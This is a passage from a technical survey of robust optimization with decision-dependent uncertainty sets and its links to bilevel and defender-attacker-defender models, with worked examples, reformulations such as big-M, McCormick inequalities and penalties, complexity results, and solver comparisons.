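The conversion in the other direction, Theorem 7, is where misreadings are most likely. It takes any optimistic bilevel program and uses the follower's feasible set as the uncertainty set. With $F$ for the leader's cost and $f$ for the follower's payoff, the result is

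$$\min_{x \in X,\; y \in U(x)} \; F(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,y) \ge f(x,u) \;\; \text{for every } u \in U(x).$$

The leader now chooses both $x$ and $y$, where $y$ is a prediction of the follower's reply. The robust constraint requires that no available alternative $u$ give the follower a higher payoff than $y$, so the values of $y$ that meet it are exactly the follower's best replies. The leader's cost is also the same in both problems, so they have the same solutions. The theorem holds even if the set is not compact, because when the follower has no best reply to some $x$, no $y$ meets the constraint and both problems exclude that $x$.

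For the follower who wants 0.2, the robust problem is

$$\min_{x,y} \; x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad |y - 0.2| \le |u - 0.2| \;\; \text{for every } u \in [0,\,1-x], \quad 0 \le y \le 1-x, \quad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

At $x = 0$, one of the alternatives is $u = 0.2$, which makes the right-hand side zero and forces $y = 0.2$. The cost is 0.4. At $x = 0.9$, the largest alternative is 0.1, so $y = 0.1$ and the cost is 1.1. No other $x$ gives a cost below 0.4, so the robust problem recovers the strategic answer.

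Finding the worst case in this problem means searching $U(x)$ for a reply the follower would prefer to $y$, whether or not it harms the leader. If such a reply exists, the prediction was wrong. In a plain worst-case model, the search is over the same set but for the reply with the highest cost to the leader, and the solution is $x = 1$ with a cost of 1. Both problems are robust and use the set from 0 to $1-x$, but they differ because only the first contains the follower's payoff.

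The modeler therefore still has to find out what the attacker wants, because the theorem only moves that information from the follower's objective into a constraint. If the modeler has the wrong payoff, the reply that satisfies the constraint will be the wrong one.

Goerigk and colleagues note that the uncertainty set in Theorem 7 is an ordinary fixed set when the follower's constraints do not involve $x$. Stackelberg's original kind of game is an example. In the version that Som and colleagues describe, two firms make the same product, and one announces its output before the other decides. Suppose the unit cost is 3 and the price is 15 minus total output. If the leader makes $x$ units, the follower maximizes its profit by making $(12 - x)/2$. Knowing this, the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes 3, so the price is 6 and the leader's profit is 18.

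The leader's output changes which choice is most profitable for the follower but leaves all of the follower's choices available. If the follower were hostile but had the same options, it would flood the market until the price fell to zero, and the leader would do best to produce nothing. The leader's decision to produce 6 units therefore depends on the follower's aims. In the road network example, by contrast, the decision changes which options the opponent has, and the opponent's only aim is to do harm.

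Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) use the conversion in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* to give a new proof that linear bilevel optimization is in NP. This means that whenever the leader can achieve a given cost, a short piece of evidence exists that lets us verify it quickly.

A linear robust problem can become harder when decisions can tilt the sides of the uncertainty set as well as shift them. If decisions and unknowns are both continuous, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the set is fixed. When the set moves with the decisions, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. If the decisions are bounded whole numbers and the unknowns are continuous, the problem is NP-complete whether the set is fixed or moving. Letting the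 set move therefore does not put the problem in a harder class for a defender choosing among yes-or-no measures, although it can still take longer to solve.

### Followers with several best replies

Theorem 7 covers the optimistic convention only. Under the pessimistic one, the leader has to prepare for every best reply, so the natural uncertainty set is the set of best replies itself. Following Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2013), in *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, Remark 9 of Goerigk and colleagues describes it through the follower's optimal value $\chi(x)$:

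$$\{ u \in U(x) : f(x,u) \ge \chi(x) \}, \qquad \chi(x) = \max_{v \in U(x)} f(x,v).$$

In the example, $\chi(x)$ is 0 up to $x = 0.8$ and $0.8 - x$ for larger $x$. Usually no such formula exists, and finding $\chi(x)$ means solving the follower's problem again for every $x$.

Followers who solve linear programs are an exception. If the follower maximizes $g^\top u$ subject to $Du \le d + \Delta x$, then every vector of nonnegative multipliers $\alpha$ with $D^\top \alpha = g$ gives an upper bound of $(d + \Delta x)^\top \alpha$ on the payoff. By duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the best payoff. A feasible reply is therefore optimal exactly when its payoff equals one of the bounds, and the modeler can write this condition into the problem without a formula for $\chi(x)$.

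A neater solution works more generally. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, review a form from earlier work in which the leader also picks a comparison point $z$ from the follower's options:

$$\min_{x \in X,\; z \in U(x)} \;\; \max_{u} \big\{ F(x,u) : u \in U(x), \; f(x,u) \ge f(x,z) \big\}.$$

The inner set contains every reply that the follower likes at least as much as $z$. Choosing a $z$ that is better for the follower shrinks this set and lowers the leader's worst case, so the leader has a reason to choose a $z$ that is best for the follower. The set then contains only the follower's best replies.

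In the example with $x = 0$, setting $z = 0.5$ allows every $u$ from 0 to 0.5, and the worst-case cost is 1. With $z = 0.3$, $u$ must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and the worst-case cost falls to 0.6. With $z = 0.2$, only $u = 0.2$ is allowed, and the cost is 0.4.

This form is a robust problem whose uncertainty set depends on the decisions $x$ and $z$, and it contains no optimal value. Goerigk and colleagues suspected, without proof, that a conversion was impossible without optimal values or similar conditions. The comparison point seems to make such a conversion possible for the pessimistic problem.

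The convention can matter as much as the payoff. Suppose the follower's payoff is the smaller of $u$ and 0.2, so it gains nothing from raising $u$ above 0.2. An attacker who wants one particular piece of help and doesn't care what else comes with it might have a payoff like this. Under the optimistic convention, the follower chooses 0.2, and the leader buys no protection and pays 0.4. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower chooses $1-x$, so the leader buys full protection and pays 1, exactly as against a hostile follower. The payoff describes the attacker's aims correctly in both cases, but it doesn't determine how much harm the attacker will do in pursuing them.

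Sometimes the leader can break a tie with very little protection. Suppose the follower chooses any $u$ from 0 to 1 with payoff $-xu$, so that any protection $x > 0$ makes harm unprofitable. At $x = 0$ the follower is indifferent, and the pessimistic cost is 2. At $x = 0.01$ the follower does no harm, and the cost is 0.01. Smaller positive values of $x$ reduce the cost further, but it jumps back to 2 at zero, so no best $x$ exists. Stein and Zemkoho consider such missing solutions a main challenge of pessimistic problems. This case still favors the defender, though, because a very small amount of protection brings the cost close to the optimistic value of zero.

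Game theorists would look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans that remain best for each player from every point in the game onward. Som and colleagues show that if both players have finitely many moves, the optimistic and pessimistic solutions each belong to such an equilibrium, but that other equilibria can exist.

For instance, suppose the leader has three moves and the follower is always indifferent between its two replies. Depending on the reply, the leader loses 1 or 10 with move A, 4 or 5 with B, and 3 or 7 with C. An optimistic leader chooses A and expects to lose 1. A pessimistic leader chooses B and expects to lose at most 5. But if the follower's planned replies would make the leader lose 10 after A, 5 after B and 3 after C, the leader does best to choose C. In every equilibrium the leader loses between 1 and 5, because 1 is the smallest possible loss and choosing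 B limits the loss to 5. The two conventions therefore give the range of losses to expect when the follower reliably picks a best reply.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) applies the pessimistic form to machine learning. If the follower may choose a slightly suboptimal response, the uncertainty set must be larger, and *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) treats that case.

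### An older version in semi-infinite programming

Lefebvre and colleagues credit Oliver Stein with first observing the similarity between robust and bilevel problems, in a 2013 book on semi-infinite programming. Stein and Still had already worked out the mathematics in 2000, without using the terminology of robust optimization.

A semi-infinite problem has finitely many decision variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each point of an index set. In a generalized semi-infinite problem, the index set also depends on the decision (Guerra Vázquez, Rückmann and colleagues, *Generalized semi-infinite programming*). A robust constraint over a continuous set $U(x)$ has this form. The applications that Stein and Still list, such as robot maneuverability and minimal-time control, come mostly from engineering and involve no adversary.

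Stein and Still also distinguish the two kinds of problem by the role of the follower's objective. In a semi-infinite problem, that objective is the leader's own constraint, so the leader needs to know only how bad the worst case is, not which reply causes it. In a general bilevel program, the leader needs to know the reply itself, because the follower's optimal value is a poor guide to the leader's cost. In the example, a leader who faces a hostile follower can work with the single formula $2-x$. For the follower who wants 0.2, the optimal payoff is 0 for every $x$ up to 0.8, so the leader cannot infer the harm from it.

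An error in the model can matter more when the follower is self-interested than when it is hostile. Confusing two of a hostile follower's replies makes little difference to the leader if they do nearly the same harm. But two replies that give a self-interested follower nearly the same payoff can leave the leader with very different losses.

Another of their examples shows that the outcome can depend on whether a constraint belongs to the leader's problem or the follower's. Both players want $x + y$ to be large. The leader chooses $x$, the follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 4, and $x + 2y$ must not exceed 8. If only the leader has to satisfy this limit, the follower ignores it and chooses $y = 4$, so the leader has to choose $x = 0$ and both get 4. If the limit instead restricts the follower's choices, the leader can choose $x = 8$, which leaves the follower only $y = 0$, and both get 8.

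Stein and Still prove that moving a constraint from the leader's problem to the follower's never makes the leader's best result worse. A misplaced constraint can therefore make the defender's result look better than it is. A constraint belongs in the attacker's set $U(x)$ only if it physically or practically binds the attacker. A harm threshold that the defender has promised not to exceed must stay in the defender's problem, because moving it into $U(x)$ would mean assuming that the attacker helps keep the promise.

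They also show that the leader may have no best decision if the uncertainty set jumps as $x$ changes, even if the set is always compact. In their example, the leader wants to make $x$ as large as possible subject to $x + u \le 0$. The follower must choose $u = 0$ when $x$ is negative, but can choose any $u$ up to 2 once $x$ reaches 0. Every negative $x$ is therefore allowed but $x = 0$ is not, so the leader can always do slightly better. Nonempty sets defined by linear constraints $Du \le d + \Delta x$ do not jump in this way.

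### Defender-attacker-defender models

Security researchers arrived at a similar structure while studying how to protect networks. According to the Center for Infrastructure Defense's *What We Do* page, the modern study of network interdiction, in which an attacker removes parts of a network to disrupt it, began with Kevin Wood's work in 1993. Security games now appear in textbooks such as *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), which also covers road tolls and electricity markets.

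Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a model with three moves. A defender hardens some assets, an attacker destroys some of those that remain vulnerable, and the defender then runs the damaged system as cheaply as possible. With $x$ for the hardening, $u$ for the attack and $y$ for the operation of the system, the problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u \in U(x)} \; \min_{y \in Y(u)} \; c^\top y.$$

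The attacker's set of possible attacks depends on which assets the defender hardens, so this is a robust problem with a decision-dependent set and an additional response by the defender. In the simplest case, the attacker has enough teams for a fixed number of attacks, so the set is a budgeted set with whole-number attacks. The modeler can either remove hardened assets from the attacker's options or leave them in and let attacks on them fail. This choice affected the result in the road network, where hardening gave only partial protection. If hardening makes an asset invulnerable, both versions give the same answer, because an attacker who maximizes damage gains nothing from an attack that is sure to fail.

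Brown and colleagues tested the model on a hypothetical power grid with 48 nodes and 69 lines. The attacker can cut four lines and the defender can protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack costs $915,023 per hour, mostly in unmet demand. An intuitive defense protects the four lines cut in that attack and uses the other four protections as well as possible. The attacker then cuts four different lines, and the cost is $538,192 per hour. The optimal defense protects only two of the four original targets and reduces the cost to $421,028 per hour. The other two remain exposed but are no longer part of the worst attack.

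The intuitive defense costs 28% more because it protects against an attack that the adversary will no longer choose once the defense is in place. Brown and colleagues criticize ranked lists of assets to protect for the same reason. In a ranked list, the top nine assets are always the top eight plus one more, but the best set of nine to protect may have nothing in common with the best set of eight.

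When a model includes a final response by the defender, it also has to specify what happens if no response is possible. In a small example by Goerigk and colleagues, the leader can pay 1 to rule out a move that would leave the last player with no feasible choice. The leader pays in a robust model, which treats that outcome as infinitely bad, but not in a three-level game that requires the opponent to leave the last player a feasible choice. Goerigk and colleagues suggest that the game might suit a competitor who works against the leader but doesn't want the whole market to collapse. It would not suit a saboteur, who has no reason to avoid a collapse. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by ensuring that the damaged system can always operate in some form, with a penalty for unmet demand.

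Their attacker maximizes damage and has a perfect model of the defender's system. They call these assumptions strong but prudent, since an attacker who knows less can do no more harm than the model predicts.

Hidden defenses can work much better than a full-information model predicts. For the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues estimated a 4% chance of detecting an infiltrator who takes the best route. Two checkpoints, an observation post, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible to the infiltrator, increased this to 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks increased it to 60%, because the infiltrator chose a route without knowing about them. Brown and colleagues expect this advantage to fade as infiltrators learn, and they treat the absolute probabilities with caution.

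The argument for assuming a well-informed attacker holds only if the attacker is hostile, because a hostile attacker's mistakes reduce the harm. Mistakes by a follower with other aims can increase it. If the follower who wants 0.2 misjudges and ends up at 0.5, the leader's cost rises from 0.4 to 1. A defender who models the attacker's aims instead of assuming the worst case therefore also risks more harm if the attacker pursues those aims badly.

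## Solving the problem when the adversary's choices are continuous

A decision-dependent robust problem has a maximization inside a minimization, which standard solvers do not accept. When the adversary's choices are continuous, dualization replaces the inner maximization with an equivalent minimization, which then merges with the outer one. For a fixed polyhedral set and continuous linear decisions, the result is an ordinary linear program. If the set depends on the decisions, the result contains products of variables, and most of the effort goes into handling them.

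### Dualizing the inner problem

Suppose the adversary does $a_i$ of damage per unit of $u_i$ and can choose any $u$ with $Du \le d + \Delta x$. For a given decision $x$, the worst damage can be written in two ways:

$$\max_{u} \{ a^\top u : Du \le d + \Delta x \} \;=\; \min_{\lambda} \{ (d + \Delta x)^\top \lambda : D^\top \lambda = a,\; \lambda \ge 0 \}.$$

The list $\lambda$ has one multiplier for each limit in the set. Every valid $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the damage, and the lowest such bound equals the most damage the adversary can do if the set is nonempty and bounded. Since the defender is already minimizing, the multipliers can be added to the defender's variables. If the solver stops early, any valid $\lambda$ it has found still gives an upper bound on the damage, even if it is not the lowest.

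On the driver's best route in the road network, with C–B protected, a full unit of budget adds 8 on E–C or 32 on C–B. Leaving out A–E, which attracts no budget, the adversary solves

$$\max \; 8u_{EC} + 32u_{CB} \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{EC} + u_{CB} \le 1, \quad 0 \le u_{EC} \le 1, \quad 0 \le u_{CB} \le 0.2,$$

and gets 12.8 from $u_{EC} = 0.8$ and $u_{CB} = 0.2$. With $\pi$ as the multiplier for the budget and a $\lambda$ for each cap, the dual is

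$$\min \; \pi + \lambda_{EC} + 0.2\,\lambda_{CB} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi + \lambda_{EC} \ge 8, \quad \pi + \lambda_{CB} \ge 32, \quad \pi, \lambda \ge 0.$$

The solution is $\pi = 8$, $\lambda_{EC} = 0$ and $\lambda_{CB} = 24$, which again gives $8 + 0.2 \times 24 = 12.8$. Adding the nominal length of 95.3 gives 108.1, as before.

The multipliers measure the effect of changing each limit on the adversary. The adversary would put an extra unit of budget into E–C, adding 8, which is $\pi$. Loosening the cap on C–B by one unit would let the adversary move a unit of budget from E–C to C–B, gaining $32 - 8 = 24$. So tightening that cap from 0.2 to 0.1 would save the driver 2.4, while cutting the budget by 0.1 would save only 0.8.

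Now let the driver decide whether to protect C–B. The cap becomes $1 - 0.8x$, and the last term of the dual becomes

$$\lambda_{CB}(1 - 0.8x) = \lambda_{CB} - 0.8\,x\lambda_{CB}.$$

The product $x\lambda_{CB}$ arises because the uncertainty set depends on $x$. It comes from the term $(\Delta x)^\top \lambda$ in the general formula, which is zero for a fixed set because $\Delta = 0$. The choice of route doesn't create a product of variables, since it affects only the damage figures on the right-hand side of the dual constraints.

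The products of the multipliers and $x$ make the problem difficult because they can create several local minima. For any fixed multipliers, the bound on the damage is linear in $x$. The worst-case damage at each $x$ is the lowest of these bounds, so it is a concave function of $x$, and minimizing it tends to lead to an edge of the allowed range of $x$.

Suppose a company runs a share $x$ of its traffic on a new system and the rest on an old one. An attack exploits the handover between them, so the share $u$ that it affects can exceed neither $x$ nor $1 - x$. Each unit of affected traffic costs 1, and each unit on the old system costs 0.2 to run. The worst-case total is

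$$0.2(1-x) + \min\{x,\, 1-x\},$$

which is 0.2 at $x = 0$, 0.6 at $x = 0.5$ and 0 at $x = 1$. A method that starts at $x = 0.3$ and improves in small steps moves everything back to the old system and stops there, although moving everything to the new one is better.

### How hard the problem is in general

Nohadani and Sharma prove that linear problems with these sets are NP-complete by starting from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_3$ is false".

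To turn this into a robust problem, let each $x_j$ be any number from 0 to 1, and let the adversary choose one number $u_i$ for each of the $m$ clauses. The decision maker wants the sum of the $u_i$ to be large. For the clause above, the set contains the limits

$$u_i \ge x_1, \qquad u_i \ge x_2, \qquad u_i \ge 1 - x_3, \qquad u_i \le 1.$$

The adversary picks the lowest value allowed, which is the largest of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $1 - x_3$. The sum therefore reaches $m$ only if every clause has an alternative whose value is exactly 1. The variables in those alternatives then give a satisfying assignment, and any variable left at a fraction can be set to either 0 or 1. Setting every variable to 0.5 doesn't help, because it adds only 0.5 per clause to the sum.

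A method that solved every such robust problem quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. If the limits on $u_i$ were constants, the same problem would be a linear program. (Nohadani and Sharma write out only clauses with two plain variables and one negated one. Setting every variable to true satisfies any list of those, so the proof needs clauses with other mixtures too, which the construction handles in the same way.)

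Chen, Sun and Yang (2022), in *Robust Optimization with Continuous Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, prove a related result, that their problem is strongly NP-hard. This means that it stays hard even when the numbers in the data are small. They reduce from a different problem, that of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into triples with equal sums. They use the limits $u \le x$ and $u \le 1 - x$, as in the traffic example. The adversary is harmless only if $x$ is 0 or 1, so a decision maker who must prevent all harm faces a yes-or-no choice even though $x$ is a continuous variable. Unless P = NP, strong NP-hardness also rules out a method that gets within any desired percentage of the optimum in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

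These theorems concern the hardest cases as problems grow, and a small model may be solvable by checking every possible $x$. Fixing $x$ also fixes the uncertainty set, which leaves an ordinary robust problem. A defender with 20 yes-or-no measures has 1,048,576 combinations to check, which takes less than 18 minutes at a millisecond each. With 40 measures, it would take almost 35 years.

### When every decision is yes or no

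If $x$ can only be 0 or 1, the product $w = x\lambda$ is either 0 or $\lambda$, which linear inequalities can express:

$$0 \le w \le \lambda, \qquad w \le Mx, \qquad w \ge \lambda - M(1-x).$$

The middle inequality forces $w = 0$ when $x = 0$, and the other two force $w = \lambda$ when $x = 1$. This is the big-M method, in which the constant $M$ must be at least as large as any value that $\lambda$ needs to take. McCormick's inequalities from 1976, which apply to the product of any two bounded variables, give the same system if $M$ is the upper bound on $\lambda$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle many of these well.

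The choice of $M$ affects both the answer and the solution time. In the road network, $\lambda_{CB}$ has to reach 24. If the modeler sets $M = 10$, the lowest bound the solver can find for the protected route is 24 instead of 12.8. The solver then recommends the long way round with G–H protected, at 109.15, and misses the better plan at 108.1. The stated guarantee still holds, because a small $M$ only excludes some of the valid upper bounds.

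Setting $M$ far too high slows the solver instead. Solvers for whole-number problems usually start by letting $x$ take fractional values, and they use the result to decide which possibilities to explore. With $M = 1{,}000$, the value $x = 0.024$ is enough to allow $w = 24$, the full effect of protection, so at this stage the allowance for protecting one road would cover about forty. This makes the first estimate far too optimistic, and the solver has to examine many more cases before it can rule out bad plans.

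Lefebvre and colleagues derive bounds that avoid both mistakes. For budgeted sets, the multiplier on a cap never needs to exceed the damage from a full deviation of that item, nor the multiplier on the budget the largest such damage. For knapsack sets, the budget's multiplier never needs to exceed the largest ratio of damage to weight. On C–B this gives $M = 32$, and the first pass then has to buy three quarters of the protection to get its full effect.

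A bound on the multipliers can also hide an empty uncertainty set. Suppose two filters together push a cap to $-0.2$, and a full deviation does 1 unit of damage. The dual then contains the term $-0.2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is unbounded, the objective falls without limit, which at least alerts the modeler. With the bound $\lambda \le 1$, the solver returns a damage of $-0.2$, which is easy to miss in a larger total. The modeler can catch this error by solving the inner maximization separately for the recommended decision.

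Some measures have more than two settings, such as a filter with five levels of strictness. *Optimization under Variable Uncertainty* (Sharma, 2020) gives the number of linear constraints needed to model such decisions. A yes-or-no decision needs three for each limit it might affect, not counting nonnegativity constraints. A decision with $s$ possible values needs $3s + 1$, so the five-level filter needs 16.

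### Versions with fewer constraints

The standard big-M version has more constraints than the road problem needs. Nohadani and Sharma point out that the cap on a road can also be written as $0.2 + 0.8(1-x)$. The dual then contains $0.2\lambda + r$, where $r$ stands for $0.8\lambda(1-x)$ and has to satisfy only

$$r \ge 0.8\lambda - Mx, \qquad r \ge 0.$$

The minimization already pushes $r$ to its lowest allowed value, so the model needs no upper limits on $r$. The model without these limits is called the modified big-M formulation.

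The other reformulation changes the adversary's problem before dualizing it. In the original problem, protecting C–B lets the adversary use the first 0.2 of the deviation there but not the remaining 0.8. The penalty version allows the full deviation but subtracts a penalty from the adversary's objective for using the 0.8 if the road is protected. With a penalty of 32 per unit, that part of the deviation adds $32 - 32 = 0$ per unit. The adversary therefore splits its budget as before, and the total is again 12.8.

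The uncertainty set is now fixed, and the decision changes only what the adversary earns from each point in it. In the dual, $x$ therefore appears on its own and never multiplies another variable. Let $\hat d_e$ be the damage from a full deviation on road $e$, $p_e$ the penalty and $\gamma_e$ the fraction of the cap that protection removes. For a given route, the dual is

$$\min \; \Gamma\pi + \sum_e (1-\gamma_e)s_e + \sum_e \gamma_e r_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi + s_e \ge \hat d_e, \quad \pi + r_e \ge \hat d_e - p_e x_e, \quad \pi, s, r \ge 0,$$

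where $\hat d_e$ counts as zero for roads off the route. The multiplier $s_e$ belongs to the part of the deviation that protection leaves in place, and $r_e$ to the part that it removes.

The penalty must be at least the multiplier the cap would have had, which is 24 for C–B. A penalty of 10 would leave the last 0.8 on C–B worth 22 per unit, and the adversary would use it, for a total of 24. This is the same error as setting $M = 10$. Nohadani and Sharma show that the damage from a full deviation is a large enough penalty whenever the damage figures and the coefficients of the shared limits are nonnegative, as they are in a budgeted set.

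The penalty version works only if $x$ is 0 or 1 and decisions do nothing except lower caps. But the shared limits can be more general than a budget, even curved, as in an ellipsoid, provided the set satisfies a technical condition on its interior.

Nohadani and Sharma timed the three versions on random road networks with 50 to 300 nodes, using 100 networks of each size. All three gave the same solutions, and the modified big-M version had the lowest median times. Median times rose with network size for all three, but less steeply for the penalty and modified big-M versions, so their advantage over standard big-M grew. The paper graphs these results but gives no speed-up factor.

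Both faster versions use two linear constraints per road, while standard big-M uses four. All three also use one constraint per node. A 300-node network of this kind has 35,880 roads, so the total falls from 143,820 constraints to 72,060. The penalty version also has a theoretical advantage. Its worst case is a convex function of the decisions, so a solver can add constraints only as it needs them, but when Nohadani and Sharma tried this, it converged slowly and needed many added constraints.

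### When the decision is continuous too

Some safeguards come in degrees, such as the share of accounts that a company reviews by hand. The methods above are then no longer exact and understate the worst case. Suppose the driver could buy half of the protection for C–B, so that the cap is 0.6. The true worst case adds $0.6 \times 32 + 0.4 \times 8 = 22.4$ to the route. McCormick's inequalities with a bound of 32 and the penalty version with a penalty of 32 both give 19.2, so a defender could not use either result as a guarantee.

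Global optimization methods close this gap by dividing the range of $x$ into pieces and applying McCormick's inequalities to each piece. The inequalities are exact at the ends of a piece, so the error shrinks as the pieces get smaller. The solver discards a piece when even the optimistic estimate for it is worse than a plan already found. The method eventually finds the best decision to any chosen accuracy, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of continuous decisions.

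Chen and colleagues use the geometry of the dual instead. They apply this to a company that pays electricity customers to reduce consumption, where the gap between promised and actual reductions depends on how much the company has asked for. In their model, the damage per unit of deviation doesn't depend on the decision, so the set of valid multipliers is the same for every $x$. Some corner of that set is always optimal, so a solver can list the corners and use yes-or-no variables to select among them. This turns the problem into an exact mixed-integer linear program.

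The two limits in the traffic example give two multipliers, which must add up to 1, so the corners are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At the first corner the objective is $x + 0.2(1-x)$, which has a minimum of 0.2 at $x = 0$. At the second it is $1.2(1-x)$, which falls to 0 at $x = 1$. The second minimum is smaller, so the solution is $x = 1$.

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of limits, and Chen and colleagues describe the full program as large and hard to solve, so they propose two faster methods. One alternates between choosing the best multipliers for the current decision and the best decision for the current multipliers. Each step is easy if the other decisions are continuous, but the method can get stuck. In the traffic example, starting from $x = 0.3$, it selects the first corner, moves to $x = 0$ and stays there. The other method, column generation, starts with a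 few corners and adds more as needed.

Both methods aim to find a good solution quickly. To judge how good it is, Chen and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities, which err on the optimistic side and so give a lower bound on the cost of any decision. If the plan's cost is close to this bound, the plan is close to optimal. The corner method does not carry over directly to the road network, because the route determines the damage figures and so moves the corners.

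### What solvers have managed

A decision-dependent robust problem can also be written as a bilevel program and solved in that form. The November 2026 version of the study by Lefebvre and colleagues compares the two approaches on three tasks: finding a shortest path, packing items under a weight limit, and choosing a portfolio. Each test had 100 randomly generated instances, ten of each size, with a limit of two hours on a single processor core.

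The bilevel approach also produces a single minimization problem, but a larger one. It consists of the dualized problem plus the adversary's choices $u$, the limits on them, and a constraint that their damage must reach the dual bound. These additions introduce new products of the adversary's choices and the defender's. Lefebvre and colleagues left out a variant based on complementarity conditions (rules about which limits bind) because it did so poorly in preliminary tests.

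The table shows which method solved more of the 100 instances within two hours.

| Uncertainty set | Shortest path | Packing | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeted, with adjustable caps | Dualization, by 17 | Dualization, by 5 | Dualization, by 24 |
| Knapsack, with an adjustable total | Both solved all 100 | Bilevel, by 10 | Dualization, by 10 |

Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the difference between the rows to the number of constraints on the adversary. Apart from simple bounds, a knapsack set adds only one constraint to the bilevel version, whereas a budgeted set adds one for the budget and one for every unknown. This explains why the bilevel approach catches up with dualization, but not why it performs better on the packing test, since its model is still the larger of the two. The bilevel approach also tended to explore fewer cases before finishing that test, so the extra constraints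 may have helped the solver rule out bad plans early. The portfolio test used the same kind of set but favored dualization, so the type of set alone does not determine which method performs better.

With knapsack sets, dualization and the bilevel method both solved all ten packing instances with 3,000 items. Dualization also solved two of the ten with 9,000 items. The bilevel method solved more instances overall, but none with more than 8,000 items. With budgeted sets, dualization solved one shortest-path instance with 275 nodes and about 30,000 roads, and the bilevel method solved none with more than 200 nodes. A defender choosing among a few dozen safeguards would have a far smaller problem than any of these.

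The shortest-path limit probably reflects the formulation more than the difficulty of the task. The budget in that test was 1% of the number of roads, enough for 22 full deviations in the smallest networks and about 300 in those with 275 nodes. In similar networks with 30 nodes, Nohadani and Sharma found that the best routes use only a few roads and that any budget beyond that goes unused. The adversary could therefore almost certainly push every road on the route to its cap, so protecting one road would not divert budget to another.

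Without this displacement, the problem can be solved one road at a time. Protection in the test cost 4 and saved a tenth of a road's length, so it was worth buying on roads longer than 40 units. Once each road's length was adjusted to reflect this, a standard shortest-path algorithm would find the best route almost immediately. The results for other prices fit this explanation. At a price of 5, only roads longer than 50 units would be worth protecting, and Lefebvre and colleagues found no protected roads in the optimal routes. Before using a general solver, a modeler should check whether the adversary's budget is small enough to force a choice between targets.

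## Solving the problem when the adversary's choices are discrete or come in stages

Many attacks are all or nothing. An attacker either cuts a power line or leaves it alone, and a break-in that takes six hours achieves nothing if it stops after five. Dualization usually gives the wrong worst case for such attacks, so solvers have to search through the possible attacks explicitly. A different difficulty arises when the defender can respond after the attack, because the worst attack then depends on the defender's best response.

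### Why dualization fails

Suppose an attacker can choose among several attacks that each take 6 hours and do 10 units of damage. With 12 hours, the attacker can carry out two and do 20 units of damage. With 11 hours, the attacker has time for only one, so the damage drops to 10. Dualization gives 18.3 instead, because it finds the worst case over a set that includes fractions of attacks, and 11 hours is enough for one and five-sixths attacks.

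That figure is still a valid guarantee, since giving the adversary extra options can't improve the defender's worst case. But it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a measure costs 3 and reduces the attacker's time from 12 hours to 11. The true total falls from 20 to 13, but if fractional attacks are allowed it seems to rise to 21.3, so the defender would reject a good measure. If a measure at the same price reduces the time from 11 hours to 7, the attacker can still carry out one attack, so the money is wasted, yet with fractional attacks the total seems to fall from 18.3 to 14.7.

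Allowing fractional attacks does not increase the worst-case damage if the attacker can make a fixed number of attacks, each target counts as one attack, and protection is complete. The worst attack then hits the most damaging unprotected targets, and splitting an attack between two targets never does more damage. *Computing Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Mixed Integer Structures* (Wang and Zeng, 2023) gives a more general condition. The matrix of limits must be totally unimodular (every square block has a determinant of 0, 1 or −1), and the limits themselves must be whole numbers. Attacks that take different amounts of time usually violate this condition.

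### How hard the discrete problem is

When the attacker's choices are continuous, we can use dual multipliers to prove that a defense keeps the damage at or below a given level whatever the attacker does, and we can check the proof with simple arithmetic. When the choices are discrete, no comparably short proof is known in general. To check a defense, we then have to confirm that no possible attack pushes the damage above that level, which is itself a hard problem.

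Such questions form the complexity class $\Sigma^p_2$. Each asks whether there is a choice for which an easily checked condition holds for every reply. A problem is $\Sigma^p_2$-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The big-M method rewrites problems with continuous attacks as ordinary mixed-integer programs of moderate size. No general method can do the same for $\Sigma^p_2$-complete problems unless $\Sigma^p_2$ equals NP, which most theorists doubt.

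Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Linear Decision-Dependent Robust Optimization* (March 2026), prove that decision-dependent robust problems with discrete attacks are $\Sigma^p_2$-complete. They start from knapsack interdiction, in which one player removes items before another packs a knapsack. Caprara and colleagues had studied its complexity in 2014. In terms of attacks, attack $i$ takes $b_i$ hours and does $b_i$ units of damage, and the attacker has $B$ hours. Blocking attack $i$ costs $d_i$, and the defender can spend $e$:

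$$\min_{x,\eta} \; \eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad d^\top x \le e, \quad \eta \ge b^\top u \;\; \text{for every } u \in U(x),$$

$$U(x) = \{ u \in \{0,1\}^n : b^\top u \le B, \;\; u_i \le 1 - x_i \}.$$

The interdiction problem is already a robust problem with a decision-dependent set, so the reduction needs no further work. Such problems are therefore hard even in a very simple model, where a defender blocks some attacks and an attacker makes the best use of limited time with the remaining attacks.

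Suppose an attacker has 11 hours and can choose among four attacks, which take 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours and do one unit of damage per hour. The defender can block two of them. If the defender blocks the two most harmful attacks, the attacker has time for both of the others and does 9 units of damage. If the defender blocks the two least harmful, the attacker has time for only one of the others and does at most 7 units, which is the lowest limit the defender can guarantee.

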